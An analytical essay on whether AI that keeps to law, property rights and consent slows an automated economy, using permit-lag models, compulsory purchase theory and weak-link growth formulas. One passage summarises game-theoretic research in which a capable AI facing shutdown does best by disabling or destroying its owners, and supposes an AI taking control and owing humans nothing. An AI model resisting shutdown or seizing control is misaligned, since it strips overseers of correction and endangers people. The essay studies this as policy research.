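# Does AI that respects law, property and consent grow the economy more slowly?

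## What are the constraints, and what would a growth penalty be?

In an automated economy, machines do the work, including making more machines. Such an economy could put its output back into more machines, and in some economists' models its output doubles in a year or two. The question is how much more slowly this economy would grow if its AI systems respected other people's rights.

*Constrained AI* obeys the law, takes property only with the owner's agreement or lawful payment, and seeks consent where people have a right to give or refuse it. *Unconstrained AI* lacks one or more of those limits. The *growth penalty* is the output or growth rate lost because AI keeps to them. Nobody has yet run a fully automated economy, so growth figures for one come from models, and the measured evidence comes from human economies.

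Suppose a firm run almost entirely by AI wants to build a data centre outside a small American town. It has the money and the chips, but it still needs power, land and the neighbours' agreement, and it faces a different constraint in getting each one.

A firm that brings in its own gas turbines to get power quickly must obey air-pollution law. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and accuses it of installing turbines without permits at Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025. According to the complaint, there were at least 27 turbines by April 2026, able to generate 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimates that they could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. It seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for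 each violation, so one violation lasting a full year could cost xAI about $45 million. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in late October 2026, but the court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Building power lines for data centres raises questions about property. The utility Georgia Power plans a transmission line that needs more than 300 parcels of land, some with homes on them, and it expects data centres to account for 70–80% of the power. In CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home*, from July 2026, some homeowners say they were told that the state would take their homes if they didn't sell.

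In many places, neighbours can block a data centre even though they own neither the site nor the turbines. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They passed five full bans and twelve partial ones. Other measures imposed temporary moratoriums, capped energy use or required a public vote before construction (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). Whalen also cites a poll in which only 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their own community, though the other 89% were not necessarily opposed. The objections are to local, physical effects. Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise and strain on the grid, alongside the benefits of jobs,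 investment and property tax revenue. Four Ohio towns banned any data centre that uses more than 25 megawatts, about a twentieth of what the Southaven turbines can supply.

Data centres are probably close to the worst case for getting consent, because they are large, loud and fixed in one place, whereas an AI that writes software doesn't need a town's approval.

The three limits overlap (once a town votes for a ban, the ban is law), but a firm can meet some without meeting all of them. It can own its site, hold every permit and still lose the vote, or have the whole town's support but no air permit. The remedies also differ, because permits take time and paperwork, owners usually want money, and voters have to be persuaded.

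### Rights with a veto and rights with a price

A landowner's power to hold up the firm depends on the kind of right the landowner has. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, drew the distinction in terms that lawyers and economists still use. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants a thing must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy the thing by paying a value set by a court or another arm of the state, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under *inalienability*, the law forbids a sale altogether or under some conditions. All three rules can apply to the same house. Its owner can turn down a neighbour's offer, the government can take it by paying compensation, and a sale the owner agreed to while drunk is not valid.

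A ballot on a data centre is closest to inalienability, because residents cannot lawfully sell the firm their votes, although it may offer the town a new school.

Compulsory purchase, the lawful taking of property for payment without the owner's agreement, is the liability rule applied to land. Americans call it eminent domain. Chen and Yeh (2016) point out in *Government Expropriation Increases Economic Growth and Racial Inequality* that it is usually called expropriation in Canada and South Africa. That usage obscures an important distinction, because a state expropriates property only when it takes it without paying in full. Constrained AI can benefit from compulsory purchase wherever the law provides for it, so the property constraint does not give every owner a veto. How much it slows growth depends a good deal on how often the law does give owners a veto.

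Calabresi and Melamed use the example of a park to explain why the law might allow compulsory purchase. A town of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in all, to turn a tract of land into a park. The tract has 1,000 owners with one parcel apiece, and each values their parcel at $8,000. The land is therefore worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the townspeople, so a sale could make everyone better off by sharing the $2 million gain.

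But the owners have good reason to hide the lowest price they would accept. If each asks for $10,100, the total is $10.1 million and the town gives up. If 999 owners sell at $8,000 each, the last can demand as much as $2,008,000, which takes the entire gain but still lets the town break even. If two owners each demand that much, the town can't afford the park. Economists use the term *holdout* for an owner who refuses to sell, or demands most of the gain, because the project cannot go ahead without that property. A transmission line across 300 parcels faces the same problem, except that the line can sometimes go around a parcel.

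A court that fixes the price at $8,000 gets the park built but may wrong an owner. Suppose one owner says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him when identical ones have sold for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may love the place. Calabresi and Melamed concede that nobody can reliably tell, and that courts fall back on an "objective" value knowing it will sometimes be too low. Chen and Yeh add that high asking prices can stall a worthwhile project, but also occur where forcing people out does them serious harm. They cite an estimate that China's government has taken land from 40 million households, many of which it underpaid.

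Whether owners can veto a sale or must accept a price can also change over time. According to Chen and Yeh, an attempt to build a baseball stadium in Brooklyn failed because a stadium did not count as a public use of the land. Fifty years later, a federal appeals court let New York take the same site for a private developer's basketball arena. The last homeowner evicted received $3 million, so compulsory purchases can be expensive.

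### Who has dropped the limits?

"Would unconstrained AI grow the economy faster?" is really several questions, and the answer depends on who has dropped which limit.

A single firm might break the law while everyone around it obeys. If the allegations about Southaven are right, xAI gained the time it did not spend waiting for permits, less whatever fines and legal bills follow. We can infer little about the whole economy from that kind of gain. Part of it is a loss to the people who breathe the smog. The firm also still relies on courts to enforce its contracts and keep trespassers off its site. If every firm broke the law, the order that made doing so profitable would disappear.

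A state might instead relax its rules for everyone inside its borders. Then nobody is breaking the law, and we would need to compare how whole economies perform under looser and stricter rules. In practice, whether a case involves a permissive state or a rule-breaking firm can depend on whose reading of the law prevails, as it does with xAI's turbines. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt from permits because they were mobile, each sitting on a trailer, and temporary, since each would stay for less than a year. The judge held that this view did not bind the court. The federal government has leaned toward the regulator's side. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports the argument that holding back xAI's model Grok would impair the armed forces' ability to keep pace with adversaries.

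Or an AI might have taken control and owe humans nothing, in which case no court can fine it and it has dropped all three limits for itself. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to study what could lead to that outcome. They argue that under present law, a capable AI whose goals its owners dislike can expect them to switch it off. Each side then does best by disabling or destroying the other, although both would be better off at peace. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, repeated trade would be worth more to each side than victory. The model's payoffs are assumptions, and different ones could change the results. Still, the model includes losses that a simple comparison of a fast economy with a slow one leaves out. An AI that stops dealing with humans as owners and customers loses resources in the conflict and goes without the trade.

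These questions are separate from whether the AI is *aligned*. Salib and Goldstein describe alignment as the degree to which an AI's goals overlap with its owner's, so a system with 80% overlap is worth much more to its owner than one with 40%. By that standard, an AI that runs the turbines without a permit because its owner wants them on tonight could be perfectly aligned. Rules can also constrain a misaligned agent. Salib and Goldstein observe that the law already deals with corporations, which they class as misaligned, goal-seeking agents, by letting them trade and own things under rules. Making AI do what its owner wants therefore does not by itself protect the neighbours, which is one reason some researchers propose AI that follows the law even against its owner's instructions.

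### What GDP leaves out

Economists would normally measure a growth penalty in GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year. But GDP is a poor measure of any penalty from the property limit in particular.

Statistical offices follow a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts. In the United Nations' *Other changes in assets and liabilities accounts*, a draft chapter for its 2025 edition, taking an asset without the owner's agreement does not count as a transaction, because transactions require mutual agreement. Statisticians instead record it on the balance sheets as an increase for the taker and an equal decrease for the owner. The United Nations' *Treatment of uncompensated asset seizures* gives much the same wording from manuals already in use.

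Suppose an AI-run firm seizes a family's $300,000 house without paying, knocks it down and builds a $5 million server hall. GDP includes the $5 million of construction but doesn't subtract the family's $300,000 loss. If the firm had bought the house, GDP would have been the same, apart from a small increase from lawyers' fees, because paying for an existing house changes who owns it and produces nothing new. Either way, GDP later loses the few thousand dollars a year of housing that the building used to provide.

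GDP also depends on how quickly things get built. If seizure gets the hall built in January and negotiation gets it built in June, GDP is higher under seizure for about half a year, and nothing in the total offsets that gain. A growth penalty measured in GDP therefore overstates what people as a whole lose when AI pays for what it uses. Under compulsory purchase, an owner who would have held out for $400,000 but gets the market value of $300,000 loses $100,000 that no account records, because balance sheets also use market values. Chen and Yeh found that American court rulings that made it easier to take land raised growth and property values, while members of racial minorities became more likely to be displaced, to be unemployed and to live in public housing.

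### Delay, level and rate

Even where GDP is a fair measure, a penalty of "10%" or "two years" can mean very different things. Constraints might delay growth once, leave output permanently lower but growing just as fast, or lower the growth rate itself.

Let two economies start with an output of 100, and let the unconstrained one double every two years. These numbers are purely illustrative.

| | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
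|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 3,200 | 102,400 | 3,276,800 |
| Growth starts two years late | 1,600 | 51,200 | 1,638,400 |
| Output 10% lower throughout | 2,880 | 92,160 | 2,949,120 |
| Doubling takes two and a half years | 1,600 | 25,600 | 409,600 |

Every gap widens in absolute terms, but only the one caused by a longer doubling time widens in proportion. The economy that started late has half its rival's output in both year 10 and year 30. The economy with the level loss stays at 90%. The economy with the longer doubling time is indistinguishable from the late starter in year 10, when it also has half its rival's output, but it has a quarter in year 20 and an eighth in year 30.

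Doubling time equals 0.69 divided by the continuous yearly growth rate, so the doubling times of 2 and 2.5 years correspond to rates of about 0.35 and 0.28. After *t* years, the ratio of the slower economy's output to the faster one's is *e* raised to the power −0.07*t*. This ratio keeps shrinking for as long as the growth rates differ, and stays constant if they are equal.

While growth is steady, a delay is equivalent to a loss in the level of output, and the size of that loss depends on how fast the economy is growing. A two-year delay reduces output at any later date by about 6% in an economy that grows at 3% a year, and by half in the faster-growing economy in the table. A 10% loss of output sets the 3% economy back three and a half years and the faster one less than four months. So permit delays that are a nuisance today would greatly reduce output in an automated economy, while a levy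 that looks heavy today would set it back only a few months. This equivalence breaks down if growth eventually stops. If the economies reach the same ceiling of land, energy or materials, one that started late catches up, and so eventually does one that grew more slowly, but a level loss is permanent.

How a constraint affects growth depends mostly on whether it applies once or repeatedly. If a town votes no, the firm loses a site and some months. If every new round of machines must wait for a permit, machines multiply more slowly for as long as the rule stands.

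## How much does waiting for permission slow an automated economy?

How much a repeated wait slows growth depends on how fast the economy would have grown without it. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that speed in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using US government accounts to calculate how quickly an economy of machines could copy itself. He includes a table showing how delays change the result. He had construction and transport delays in mind and does not apply the table to permits. It fits permits only in some cases, depending on how much a firm has already spent when the waiting starts.

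### Machines that make machines

If a country doubled its factories today, it would not double its output, because nobody would be free to work in the new ones. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives this as the reason people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace what wears out. Once robots and computers can do all the work, factories can produce their own workers, and growth can compound.

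Growth theory supports the same conclusion. Investment can readily increase the number of machines but not the number of people, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI that substitutes for people removes that limit. They estimate that the hardware for one human-equivalent AI worker costs about $15,000, based on chip prices and an estimate of how much computing the brain does. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output would grow by roughly 30% a year with no new technology. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023 chip prices.

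Binder's method is more concrete because it tracks what each industry actually buys. Input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other to make a dollar of output, such as how much electricity goes into a dollar of aluminium and how much aluminium goes into a dollar of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and adds government figures on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

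He then supposes that nobody consumes or exports anything, and looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest on its own output. On that path everything the economy makes has one of three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *Ax* is the materials that production uses up, *Dx* is the capital that replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at the rate *g*. Only one value of *g* allows every industry to produce something, and that value is the maximum growth rate. In an economy with a single industry, if $100 of machines can produce $60 of extra machines in a year after paying for materials and repairs, the growth rate is 0.60.

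In the fastest-growing mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% in the American economy today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, up from 1.1%. This matters for permits because such an economy would do about four times as much building relative to its size. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because he expects prices to change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

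### From 0.85 to 0.59

The answer also depends on how many hours a week the factories run. At today's hours, and with free labour, Binder's maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year. If every plant runs around the clock except for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, the rate rises to 0.85. He thinks a robot economy would run at least that hard, and he starts with the emergency figure and makes a series of deductions from it.

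| Cost included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Lags | 0.59 | 14 months |

The first deduction assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time employees by working round the clock. At $30 an hour, it would earn back its price in six weeks. The cost of computing is much less certain, because estimates of how much computing is needed to match a brain vary by a factor of 10,000. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth would be 0.46.

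For the second, he doubles the capital that mines and wells need, because a bigger economy must dig poorer ores and find a substitute for oil. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the oil reserves. This deduction may be too small, because when Binder separately models an economy that runs entirely on electricity, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, even at the prices he projects for 2030. A climate law that AI firms obeyed could therefore reduce growth as much as slow permits do, or more.

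The last row uses average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. People would also consume part of the output, which lowers the rate to 0.32 in Binder's illustration.

Other estimates are close to Binder's. In their 2025 work on an "industrial explosion", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that a robot workforce would double about once a year, and Binder says his result is in line with theirs. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he also cites a study of robot supply chains that found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types of robot. When he reruns his model on coarser data for other rich countries, he gets rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data he distrusts. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because Davidson and Hadshar assume full automation, as Binder does, and a stock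 of robots that starts near zero can double more easily than a national power supply.

### What an idle building costs

Suppose a firm commits steel and concrete to a factory that takes two years to open. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, those resources would have grown about fivefold in that time if the firm had put them into something productive immediately. Binder accounts for this in the model by raising the capital each industry needs. He multiplies the cost of a building by roughly *e* raised to the power of the growth rate times the lag, in years, between paying for the building and using it. A longer lag lowers the growth rate, and a lower growth rate reduces the multiplier for any given lag, so he repeats the calculation until the results stop changing.

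The table below gives growth rates for different average lags. It includes the cost of robots and computing but not the extra cost of mining and fuel, so it starts from 0.79.

| Lag on equipment | Structures: no lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
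| 0.50 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

An average lag of 0.25 years on structures corresponds to about six months of building, because a builder pays for the work as it is done and the last materials go into use almost immediately. Six months is fast but possible. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one or two years.

If every finished building had to stand empty for another 21 months until an official let it open, the average lag on structures would be two years. With equipment lags of 0.1 years, growth would fall from 0.70 to 0.48 a year, and the doubling time would rise from about 1.0 years to 1.4. After ten years of steady growth at those rates, the economy without the extra wait would be about 1,100 times its original size and the one with it about 120 times, a ninefold gap. After twenty years the gap would be about eightyfold. These totals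 are not forecasts, since technology and resources would change long before then.

Growth falls by about a third in this example. The wait raises the effective cost of structures from 1.2 to 2.6 times their price, which alone would cut growth by more than half. But equipment makes up about half the capital in the fastest-growing mix, and its lag hasn't changed. A wait to switch on equipment also slows growth. Raising the equipment lag from 0.1 to 0.5 years, with the lag for structures at 0.25 years, lowers growth from 0.70 to 0.61.

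The first few months of waiting slow growth the most. In the 0.1-year row, the first year of lag on structures lowers growth by 0.16, and the second year lowers it by another 0.11. Eliminating a three-month delay would therefore raise growth more than shortening a two-year delay by three months.

Erdil and Besiroglu model delay differently, letting actual investment catch up gradually with the amount that people save. If I take Binder's 0.79 as the rate without delay, a typical delay of 15 months on all capital lowers it to 0.49 in their model, the same rate Binder gets from a two-year lag on structures alone.

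They call the effect small enough to ignore. That is reasonable for their question of whether growth could speed up tenfold, but losing two-fifths of the growth rate is a large penalty.

Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the summary of a podcast interview with Binder from July 2026, describes his result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The lag table supports this only if the regulation leaves little capital idle, or if a doubling time of 1.4 years counts as roughly annual.

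All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Waiting slows growth even more while the economy is still shifting from today's mix. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of progress, because everything needs energy and power stations take so much capital to build. If the economy invests half its output, energy output first doubles after 2.6 years when new capital works immediately, and after 5.8 years when all of it arrives a year late. A one-year wait delays the doubling by more than three years, probably because the waits come one after another. A firm can't equip a power station until the turbine works has opened, and the turbine works may have had to wait for a foundry.

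### Waiting before spending

In the 21-month example, firms build first and then wait, which most would try to avoid. Duke University's *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* puts the revenue of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at about $29 million a day. If a finished centre sits idle for 21 months, its owner forgoes about $18 billion, and the chips, transformers and cooling plant produce nothing. If the owner gets the permit first and then builds, the centre opens on the same day and forgoes the same revenue, but the chips and transformers can be used elsewhere in the meantime.

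If firms wait for permits before they spend, the whole economy starts growing later but doesn't grow more slowly. When every project needs a 21-month permit, firms can build little at first, and the boom begins 21 months late. From then on, permits arrive for applications that firms filed earlier, and capital doesn't have to stand idle. An economy that grows at 0.70 and starts 21 months late has a bit less than a third of the output it would otherwise have had, but that fraction doesn't shrink over time. Firms could avoid even that loss by filing before the robots were ready.

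Firms would have to file many applications, though. At a growth rate of 0.70, an economy starts 3.4 times as many projects 21 months from now as it starts today, so today's applications must already cover that larger number. The number of applications would grow as fast as the economy, and human officials might not be able to keep up. Firms would also need to secure sites early. Holding land costs them money, but it slows growth less than holding machinery, because idle machinery could have been making more machines.

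The bigger difficulty is knowing what to apply for. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reports that data-centre designers now routinely restart their designs well into a project because new chips, networks or cooling systems have appeared since it began. If a permit specifies the equipment, a redesign may send the firm to the back of the queue. A permit that limits only a site's megawatts, noise and emissions would remain valid after most changes of chip.

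A firm waiting for permission to use a new design can always keep its capital busy by building the old design it already has permission for, but the wait still slows growth. If designs improve by 20% a year, equipment from a two-year-old design is about 30% less productive than the newest. Where machines make machines, less productive machines mean a lower growth rate.

Binder's model holds technology fixed, so firms in it could plan years ahead. If they could apply for permits in advance, the permit system would mostly just delay their start. But Binder doesn't expect technology to stay fixed for long. He writes that within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and transform production. Firms would find it hardest to apply in advance during that period, when growth might be fastest.

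One project's wait can also leave another project's capital idle. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, transmission lines take seven to ten years on average, mostly because of permitting. The company building the line spends little during those years, but a finished server hall that needs the line sits idle unless its owner finds power elsewhere, as xAI did with its turbines in Southaven. Some waits can't happen before construction starts. Inspectors can only test a plant that exists, and a court may halt one that is half built.

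Real permits would therefore fall between the two cases. For standard factories on already approved sites, the late start is the better guide. The fall from 0.70 to 0.48 is closer to an upper estimate for a wait of this length, because it happens only if every building in the economy stands idle for 21 months. It is still a useful warning about final inspections, grid connections and lawsuits, which come after most of the money has been spent.

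### Would growth be that fast?

Many economists doubt that AI will bring anything like annual doublings. Binder replies that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. He grants that it may be right, but calls it a claim about technology rather than economics. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but show very little about how likely it is. The tables support Grilo's objection, since they show what the machines could do if people used nearly all of them to make more machines, but not whether people would do so.

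*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, replies directly to Erdil and Besiroglu. It first objects that growth in their models eventually fades if doubling capital gives even slightly less than double the output. This is correct, but the fading can be slow. If each doubling of capital raised output by only 87%, capital would still be growing at about four-fifths of its original rate after it had grown tenfold. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that growth will continue forever, but much weaker against the claim that it could be fast for a decade.

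The essay's second objection is that production has to end in something people want, so an economy that builds machines only to build more machines will end up with the equivalent of ghost cities. Binder expects rivalry between firms and between states to keep reinvestment high. Neither view has much evidence behind it, because no economy has ever had this option.

The third objection, made in the essay, is that growth on this scale would have to break existing rules, so anyone who predicts it is implicitly predicting "massive property rights violations". If so, AI that kept to the rules would lose nearly all of the explosive growth. In the lag table, however, the model economy grows at 0.48 a year even when every building stands idle for 21 months, which is far faster than any real economy. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that permit delays alone wouldn't rule out very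 fast growth.

Permission delays might determine whether growth counts as explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu set the threshold at 30% a year, which is a continuous rate of 0.26. Binder's rate after consumption is 0.32 when structures lag by six months. In the lag table, lengthening that lag from six months to two years lowers growth by about 27%. The same proportional drop would reduce Binder's rate from 0.32 to about 0.23, just under the threshold.

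Erdil and Besiroglu discuss regulation too, but mainly rules aimed at AI itself, such as limits on large training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals, and copyright rulings that keep data out of training. They judge it unlikely (a 10–33% chance) that such rules will block explosive growth. They argue that governments would be giving up enormous gains, and that limits get harder to enforce as training a given AI gets cheaper every year. Their main historical example is England, which tried and failed to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country from the 1780s to the 1840s. They admit that history offers few, if any, technologies that could raise output tenfold. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, lists regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth.

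Rules can slow growth a lot without blocking explosive growth. Rules that cut growth from 0.60 to 0.30 would not have blocked it by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, but after ten years they would have left the economy with a twentieth of the output it would otherwise have had. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That's fair for predicting a date, but a few lost years are a large loss to an economy that doubles annually.

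If growth stays as slow as sceptics expect, the penalty for waiting is smaller too. The sceptic debating Besiroglu in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* observes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through electricity, industrial chemistry and computers. At that rate, leaving capital idle costs little. Binder notes that a two-year lag adds about 10% to the effective cost of a building when the cost of capital is 5%, but multiplies it by about 2.6 when the economy grows at a rate of 0.48 a year.

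In such an economy, the supply of workers and new ideas sets the long-run growth rate, so more expensive buildings would mostly lower the level of output, by perhaps 2 or 3%. Even if waiting cut a 3% growth rate by a third, as in Binder's table, output after ten years would be about 9% lower, compared with nearly 90% lower in the automated economy. If AI adds only about 1% to American GDP over a decade, as in one forecast that Binder criticises, delaying it can lower GDP by no more than about 1% by the end of that decade.

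## How much do payments to owners and human approvals slow growth?

Paying for a site doesn't leave machines idle the way waiting for a permit does. The payment slows growth only if the owner spends it on things that don't make more machines.

In an automated economy, growth is roughly the maximum growth rate multiplied by the share of output that people reinvest. Binder's maximum rate, after accounting for ordinary building lags, is 0.59 a year. If owners receive 5% of output and consume all of it, growth falls to 95% of that, or about 0.56. The doubling time lengthens by only about three weeks, but the loss compounds, so output is a quarter lower after ten years than it would have been, and 45% lower after twenty.

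Binder gives a bigger example of the same effect. He calculates that if the economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months. That implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83, close to his figures before he allows for costlier mining and lags. With a maximum rate of 0.59, the doubling time would be about 28 months, or slightly less, because lags reduce growth less when the economy is growing more slowly.

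Five per cent is a reasonable guess at what owners of land and minerals might receive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, puts the share of natural resources in today's output below 5% and reports no appreciable rise. The calculation above takes the 5% from what firms have left after paying for materials and repairs. If it were instead a royalty on sales, and those costs took half of a firm's revenue, it would take 10% of what is left, and growth would fall to 0.53.

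How much a payment slows growth depends on how much more of it the owner consumes than the firm's shareholders would have. If a landowner invests the whole sum in robot factories, the payment is just a transfer and doesn't slow growth. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, so payments to ordinary homeowners probably do slow growth a little.

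In the first few years, even payments that owners consume may barely slow growth. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the shift from today's mix of industries, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. If plants run around the clock and new capital works immediately, the first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years at a 70% saving rate, 2.6 years at 50% and 3.8 years at 30%.

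### When growth makes sites scarce

Landowners will raise their rents if the economy around them doubles every year. Whether their share of output also rises depends on how easily firms can use less land per unit of output, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it equals 1, rents double whenever output doubles, so owners who start with 5% of output keep 5%. If it is below 1, their share rises towards 100%, and the shortage of land eventually stops growth.

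If the elasticity is 0.5 and owners start with a 5% share, their share rises in proportion to output, to 10% after one doubling, 20% after two and 40% after three. Output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many machines the economy builds.

Most of that slowdown comes from the limited supply of land, so an AI that seized land would reach the same limit. Respecting property slows growth only to the extent that owners consume their rents. That effect could become large once owners receive 40% of output, but the gap between the two economies couldn't keep widening, because the one that seizes land stops growing too.

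Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of this kind is a long way off. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. A single owner can't charge whatever he likes either, because a firm will pay at most the going rate plus the extra cost of using its next-best site. He can charge much more than the going rate only if the alternatives are much worse or he is a holdout.

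### A fixed number of approvals

If people can approve only a fixed number of projects a year, and every project is the same size, output rises by the same amount each year. Suppose output starts at 100 and approvals let it rise by 59 a year, an initial growth rate of 59%. After ten years output is 690 and the growth rate has fallen below 9%. Without the cap, output would have kept growing at 59% a year, compounded continuously, and reached about 36,500. If 5% of factories and equipment wears out each year and replacements need approval too, output can never exceed 1,180.

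Spare capacity to approve projects doesn't help for long. If people could approve ten times as many projects as the economy needs at the start, the cap on approvals would begin to limit growth after 3.9 years. Another tenfold increase in capacity would delay this by another 3.9 years.

A cap on the number of human decisions limits growth less if projects get bigger. If the typical project doubles in size whenever the economy does, the number of decisions never has to rise. In general, once a cap binds, the economy's growth rate tends towards the growth in the number of decisions plus the growth in project size. If decisions increase by 1% a year with population and projects grow by 20% a year, the economy eventually grows at about 21% a year. To keep up with a growth rate of 0.59, though, projects would have to be 365 times as large after ten years, and people often object to a project because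 of its size. The four Ohio towns have already ruled out larger data centres by banning any above 25 megawatts.

A standing permission goes further, because one decision covers every project that meets its terms. For example, a town might approve an industrial zone where anyone may build within set limits on noise and emissions. The town would need to vote again only if the zone filled up or a firm wanted something the terms didn't cover. The cap would then apply only to new zones and new kinds of machine, although firms might propose new kinds very often if technology were changing fast.

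There is some reason to expect people to approve AI slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in safety-critical areas the use of AI lags decades behind what it can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit the speed of adoption. Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it and getting those products adopted, and stresses the big gap between a model and a useful product. People's caution amounts to a delay if they need convincing only once, but it works more like an approval cap if they have to check each new use separately.

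Binder partly answers this by arguing that a machine economy needs construction, machining and assembly, so whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers doesn't affect how fast that economy can grow. That seems right about hospitals, though slow adoption there would still do patients a lot of harm. The argument is less convincing for power stations, chemical works and self-driving excavators, where mistakes also kill people.

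### Weak links

Radiology is a common example of slow adoption. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect, a British magazine, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks we should expect this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. He calls the tasks that hold back everything else *weak links*. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of faulty rubber seals, however well everything else worked.

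Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into a formula. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. In their model, each task is a drag on output, and the drag shrinks as the economy does more of that task. Infinite productivity in the automated tasks removes their share *s* of the total drag but leaves the rest.

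They apply the formula to cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With *s* at one third, 1 / (1 − *s*) is 1.5, and raising that to the power 0.43 gives a rise in output of less than a fifth. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a 19% gain from automating half of all inputs. The formula gives the same gain with an elasticity of 0.2.

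The results are very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, automating a third of GDP would more than triple output. But there is decent evidence that σ is low. Jones and Tonetti note that the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if extra computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

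Human approval looks like a weak link that would limit output even if it made up a small share of costs. Suppose machines do everything else infinitely well, and approvals account for 5% of costs. By the formula, output can rise at most 3.6-fold. The limit is about sevenfold if approvals account for 1% of costs, and 19-fold if they account for 0.1%. Once output reaches the limit, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at approving things. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year.

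Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are gone. That may be true of jobs people do only because machines can't do them yet. But a homeowner's consent remains hers to give, however capable machines become. Trammell and Korinek likewise mention that overseeing AI might remain human work after full automation.

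### Can freed workers give consent?

Binder responds to the weak-links argument by saying that people who lose their jobs to machines can do the work that remains. If humans must still do one task in 20, moving everyone to that task lets production grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that takes about five years, and he expects we would probably know how to automate the remaining tasks by then.

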